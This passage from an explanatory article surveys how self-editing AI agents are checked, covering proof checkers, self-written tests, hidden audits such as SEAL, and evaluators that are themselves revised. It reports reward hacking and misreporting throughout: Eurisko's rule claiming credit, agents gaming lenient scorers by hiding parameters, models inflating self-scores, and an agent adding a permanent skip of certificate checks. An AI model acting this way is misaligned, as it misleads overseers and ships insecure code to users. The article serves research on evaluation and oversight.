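A second, independently written checker gives some protection, much as Wheeler's second compiler does against a compromised one. But according to Lean's notes on another bug, an independent checker accepted the same false proof.

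Researchers can also verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of Lean's checker written in Lean, with a proof that parts of it are correct. During this work, researchers found one bug that could have let a false proof through. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency without assuming something stronger, so verifying the checker can remove programming errors, but people still have to trust the logic.

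### Safe in a stated sense, or better?

Proving that a change is safe requires different information from proving that it is an improvement. To show that `multn` is conservative, Amin needed only the old rule and the new one, not evidence that anybody wants to multiply numbers that way. A rule that gave `(2 3 4)` the value 7 would also pass the gate, because the original language gave that expression no value.

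A safe change can still make an agent worse. An agent in L3M could write a thousand tools that nobody needs, and each could pass every check. The model would then have to process a thousand more descriptions when choosing a tool. In Fallenstein and Kumar's example, an operating system that did nothing would also be safe, because it would never overwrite the protected file.

Sometimes an improvement has an exact definition. If an agent rewrites a decompression routine to run faster, a proof can establish that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input, and someone can time them both. The Gödel machine would also have to establish how often it will decompress files and whether it has a better use for its time. For a coding agent's new debugging strategy, improvement has no such exact definition, because the strategy's value depends on which bugs turn up and how the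 model uses the advice.

Eisenach and colleagues divided their evaluation along these lines. They based the guarantees on theorems, which they said no experiment could add to, and used the benchmark to measure how much work the agents could still do.

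## How reliable are tests as the condition for a self-edit?

Most self-editing systems use tests, not proofs, to decide which edits to keep. Such a system can raise its test score without getting better at the work, a problem programmers encountered in the early 1980s.

### Eurisko's rules and their credit

Eurisko was a Lisp program that Douglas Lenat built at Stanford to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored each concept as a record with named slots, and each heuristic as the same kind of record. A heuristic that could modify concepts could therefore modify heuristics too.

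Each record in Eurisko had a worth value between 0 and 1000 and a slot for its creator, which was either a person or the rule that had produced it. The journalist George Johnson reports that every creator slot contained Lenat's name when Eurisko began its experiments, and that the names of rules gradually filled more of them. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, one rule entered its own name as the creator of other useful rules, which made Eurisko use it more often. The rule could take credit for discoveries it hadn't made because the creator slot was ordinary data that a rule could overwrite.

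Lenat himself was one safeguard. After about every 12 hours of running time, he read through the results, removed heuristics that looked invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. Eurisko could also edit its own control code, but Lenat reports that this "has always resulted in bugs".

Eurisko found weaknesses even in a scoring system it couldn't edit. Lenat had it design fleets for tournaments of the wargame Traveller, which has more than 100 pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat acknowledged that most of these discoveries were loopholes with little application to real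 ships. This didn't matter in a tournament, but an agent that improves on a benchmark is supposed to get better at work outside it. In 2025, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine passed a check without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

### When the agent writes the tests

An agent that maintains its own tests has more control over its score than Eurisko's rules did. To measure the effect, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had seven language models write programs to play the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. Each run began with a weak program and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results, then edited both the program and the tests.

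Guo and colleagues compared two measures of the final program. The self-score, from 0 to 1, came from the model's own tests. The hidden evaluation averaged the program's score over 30 complete episodes that the model never saw. These episodes also ran under changed conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of performing the new one.

All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. In 15 of them, the program did worse than random play, and six of these programs lost every point in Pong. Part of the gap between self-scores and actual play probably comes from the changed conditions, which the models could not observe. But users of a deployed agent also do things its tests didn't anticipate.

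Some models never found a good program, even though their tests were already passing, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all of its own tests passed.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the failure varies with capability: weaker models tend to overwrite good strategies, while stronger ones are more stable but still misjudge how they will do under the hidden conditions. The results support the claim about misjudgment better than the claim about stability. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score in all five games, including Pong, where it lost every point, and Seaquest, where it scored 0. But in a separate Breakout comparison, its final score was less than half its best, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, finished about a third below its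 best.

Stricter rules for the self-written tests didn't solve the problem. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stronger, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of the six models in this comparison did worse on Breakout than with no rule. A model can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong conditions, and a program that beats a trivial one may be worse than the version it replaces.

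Guo and colleagues also state a mathematical limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects an edit that does no harm, and β the chance that it accepts one that makes the agent worse. Then:

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(*P*₊, *P*₋)

Here *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probability distributions of the visible evidence after a harmless edit and after a harmful one. TV is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. Let *R* be the event that the gate rejects the edit. Then α = *P*₊(*R*) and β = 1 − *P*₋(*R*), so α + β = 1 − (*P*₋(*R*) − *P*₊(*R*)). The limit follows because the difference in brackets can't be larger than TV.

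If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40% or more. A coin toss is only slightly worse, with a total of 1. Self-written tests can still be useful, because TV can be close to 1 when harmful edits produce obvious failures.

### A hidden test with a one-bit answer

Guo and colleagues' remedy, which they call SEAL, adds a hidden test, or audit, before each edit takes effect. The model still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide what to keep. The system instead plays the current program and the proposed one through a small fixed set of games. These games are separate from the model's tests and from the final hidden evaluation. If *b* is the current program's score and *c* is the new one's, the system accepts the edit when:

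*c* ≥ *b* − max(*d*, *r* × |*b*|)

Scores vary by chance, so the constants *d* and *r* set how large a drop to tolerate. For example, if *b* is 20, *d* is 1 and *r* is 0.1, the new program must score at least 18. If it scores lower, the system restores both the old program and the old tests, because the new tests might have the same mistake as the new program. The only feedback the model receives is whether the system accepted the edit.

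In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference score is 30.5. These are the averages over three runs for each model:

| Model | Self-score without SEAL | Hidden score without SEAL | Hidden score with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.94 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 | 7.9 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.77 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.99 | 19.1 | 35.1 |
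| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.00 | 5.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 15.2 |

All six models improved, but some results varied widely between runs. Doubao's score with SEAL has a half-range of 26 points. In twelve comparisons on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, SEAL raised the final score in nine, left it unchanged in two and lowered it slightly in one. Both unchanged results were in Pong, where the program lost every point with or without SEAL; a gate can preserve a good program only if the model finds one.

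Keeping the audit's scores secret also helped. When Guo and colleagues revealed the scores to the models, five of the six did worse than with plain SEAL and none did better. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for keeping the audit secret. If a proposed program can work out what the gate will decide about it, it can perform badly when accepted and well when rejected. By Kleene's recursion theorem, such a program exists for any computable gate that always gives an answer, so every such gate is wrong about some program. Asking the system to find some improvement instead of judging each edit doesn't help, because the proposals can depend on the result of that search too. Secrecy makes a program that defeats the gate much harder to build, though each accept or reject still reveals a little about the audit.

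Much of SEAL's benefit may come from restoring old versions. In a smaller Breakout experiment with four models and equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that used the model's own tests and restored the old version after a failure reached 13.9. But in the main experiment, the same kind of gate did worse than no protection for three of the five models that finished. It is unclear how much the hidden games add beyond restoring old versions.

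The audit can also be wrong. In a longer run, an edit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL accepted the edit and then rejected the next 19, so it kept the version with the lower hidden score. SEAL also compares each edit only with the latest version, so it could accept a series of edits that each cause a small loss.

### Errors in fixed evaluators

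An evaluator can be wrong even if the agent can't modify it. For the Infinity Machine's main problems, Ganesan wrote the scoring programs and kept them in the protected kernel, but two of them were exploitable for a full round of search before Ganesan fixed them. Agents gamed lenient scoring four times in all. In one task, they had to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. One agent reported a network with a single parameter, but under strict counting it had five. The agent had rewritten the other four as constants in the code, which the scoring program didn't count. Of the 39 runs that beat the version they started from, eight got some or all of their gain from scoring that Ganesan later corrected.

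In two of the four cases, the agents described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Reading those reports is therefore an easy extra check, though it works only when an agent reports what it did.

In another case, no agent was trying to exploit anything. The Infinity Machine can also choose a problem and write the scoring program by itself. In one such run, Ganesan named a table of record sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list in order, and an agent chose the entry for 31 inputs. The best known network of that kind has 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order:

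| Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| 186 | 1.0 |
| 180 (the record) | 0.455 |
| 179 (would be a new record) | 0.364 |

The Infinity Machine ran the scoring program on known cases, had a second agent attack it, and had a third check the final answer without seeing the program. These checks tested whether the program accepted valid networks, but none tested whether it ranked shorter ones higher. The search didn't find a network with 179 comparisons, but if it had, the system would have treated it as a worse result and left it out of the final report.

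Widely used benchmarks have errors too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of SWE-bench, the benchmark behind many of the scores in this field. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening produced a cleaner set of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Errors in about 5% of tasks can't account for gains as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They matter more when solving one extra task is enough for an edit to be adopted, as it can be in Self-Harness.

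The tests that come with an agent's code may also miss most changes in its behaviour. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, which searches for small, sensitive sets of tests. On a simple coding agent, the tests it found rejected 59.9% of the edits that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the tests in the agent's own repository. TeSearch's tests also wrongly rejected 4.0% of the edits that left behaviour the same.

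An agent can also learn something harmful from benchmark tasks. Pu and colleagues report an experiment with Hyperagents in which researchers planted tasks that used untrusted security certificates. In response, the meta agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

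A correct evaluator can still limit an agent's progress if the maximum score is too easy to reach. Ganesan asked agents to reduce the energy that a chip design used per operation, and gave the maximum score for halving the original 578.9 units. Both agents in the first round did better than that, so no later design in the session could score higher, and one agent returned its starting design unchanged. After Ganesan changed the target for the maximum score to 100 units, the agents reduced the figure to 128.8. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that a self-improving system can get only as good as the signal that stands in for human judgment.

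### Improving without benchmark scores

Some of these problems would go away if an agent could choose its edits without scores. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a system called ELITE that does this. One of its designers is Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine. Each generation has five steps:

1. The agent reads its own source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes several improvements, each aimed at a particular limitation.
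2. It makes each improvement in a separate copy of the current agent.
3. Scripts discard any copy that doesn't load, lacks a required interface or changes something outside the permitted area.
4. The model compares the remaining copies and decides which improvements work together, overlap or conflict. It then writes one new version that combines the compatible ones.
5. Stricter scripts check that the new version can call tools and run its main loop. If it can't, the current agent stays.

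No step runs a new agent on a benchmark task. Ren and colleagues tested the final agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software issues:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that also selects by score | 88.3% |

ELITE scored within two tasks of the best result. Its search took less than a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's and about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Without further changes, the ELITE agent averaged 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

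These results seem to conflict with *Harness-R1*, which found that strong models gave unstable results when they edited a scaffold without running the agent. ELITE may avoid this by building several versions and comparing their code before choosing one. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the filter in step 3, so ELITE also depends heavily on its scripts. But the scripts only establish that an agent runs, so improvement depends on how well the model can judge code by reading it. Models know a lot about building coding agents, and the method may work less well where they know less. Ren and colleagues still needed benchmark scores after the search to find out that it had worked.

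### Checking a revised evaluator

Other researchers let the evaluator improve along with the agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists systems that revise their own marking criteria, systems that train the model that checks answers, and one whose criterion evolves alongside the agents. Scores may then rise because the marking has become easier. Pu and colleagues cite work in which graders became more lenient although the agents had not improved.

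In *RecurSE* (2026), a language model learns to judge answers against a list of rules. A copy of the model scores its reasoning from 0 to 4, and this score is the only reward. Because the copy is updated at every step, the judge and the copy could develop the same errors. To guard against this, the system also tracks the judge's performance on human-verified cases and uses the result to decide when to stop training.

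Veritas, which writes scoring programs for tasks that lack them, uses a similar outside standard. Over 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed changes to how Veritas writes these programs. Zhang and colleagues kept a change only if the resulting programs agreed better with the benchmarks' official verdicts on a separate set of tasks, and only four changes passed. Before relying on the official programs in their final tests, they checked those programs too. Depending on the benchmark, an official program had to accept a known correct solution, reject some wrong ones and give the same verdicts when run three times. They also deleted one check at a time from some official programs to see whether any test case exposed the deletion.

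Pu and colleagues propose a more general method for a system that revises its own evaluator. The researchers keep a set of frozen candidates, which are saved versions of the agent or saved edits. They score every candidate with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference that the system can't influence. Here is an invented example with four edits:

| Edit | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Protected reference |
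|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | accept | improvement |
| B | accept | reject | harmful |
| C | reject | accept | improvement |
| D | reject | accept | harmful |

The old and new evaluators reach different decisions on B, C and D. Rescoring old candidates under both evaluators would reveal these differences, but not whether the new decisions are correct. According to the reference, the new evaluator is right about B and C and wrong about D, so someone can then examine D to find the cause of the error.

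Pu and colleagues have not tested this proposal. A good reference may depend on expert review, which is too slow and expensive for every edit but practical for an occasional change of evaluator, so the reference may not be able to replace the evaluator. A harder problem is that an agent working under the new evaluator may find a loophole that none of the frozen candidates used, so the set needs new examples from time to time.

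Even a hidden reference becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a gate has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a useless edit, the chance that it accepts at least one in 40 independent attempts is about 87%. Pu and colleagues describe SGM, a method that divides a total error allowance among the attempts. For instance, the gate could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second and half the previous amount each time after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Later edits then need much stronger evidence to pass.

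The calculation becomes harder when the agent uses earlier results to choose its next edit. A method called REUSE handles this by giving the agent only a pass or fail result for each edit, as SEAL does. Ten pass-or-fail decisions can produce at most 1,024 histories, and REUSE divides its error allowance among them. The guarantee holds only if the evaluation set was independent of the agent at the start, and only for the kinds of task the set represents.
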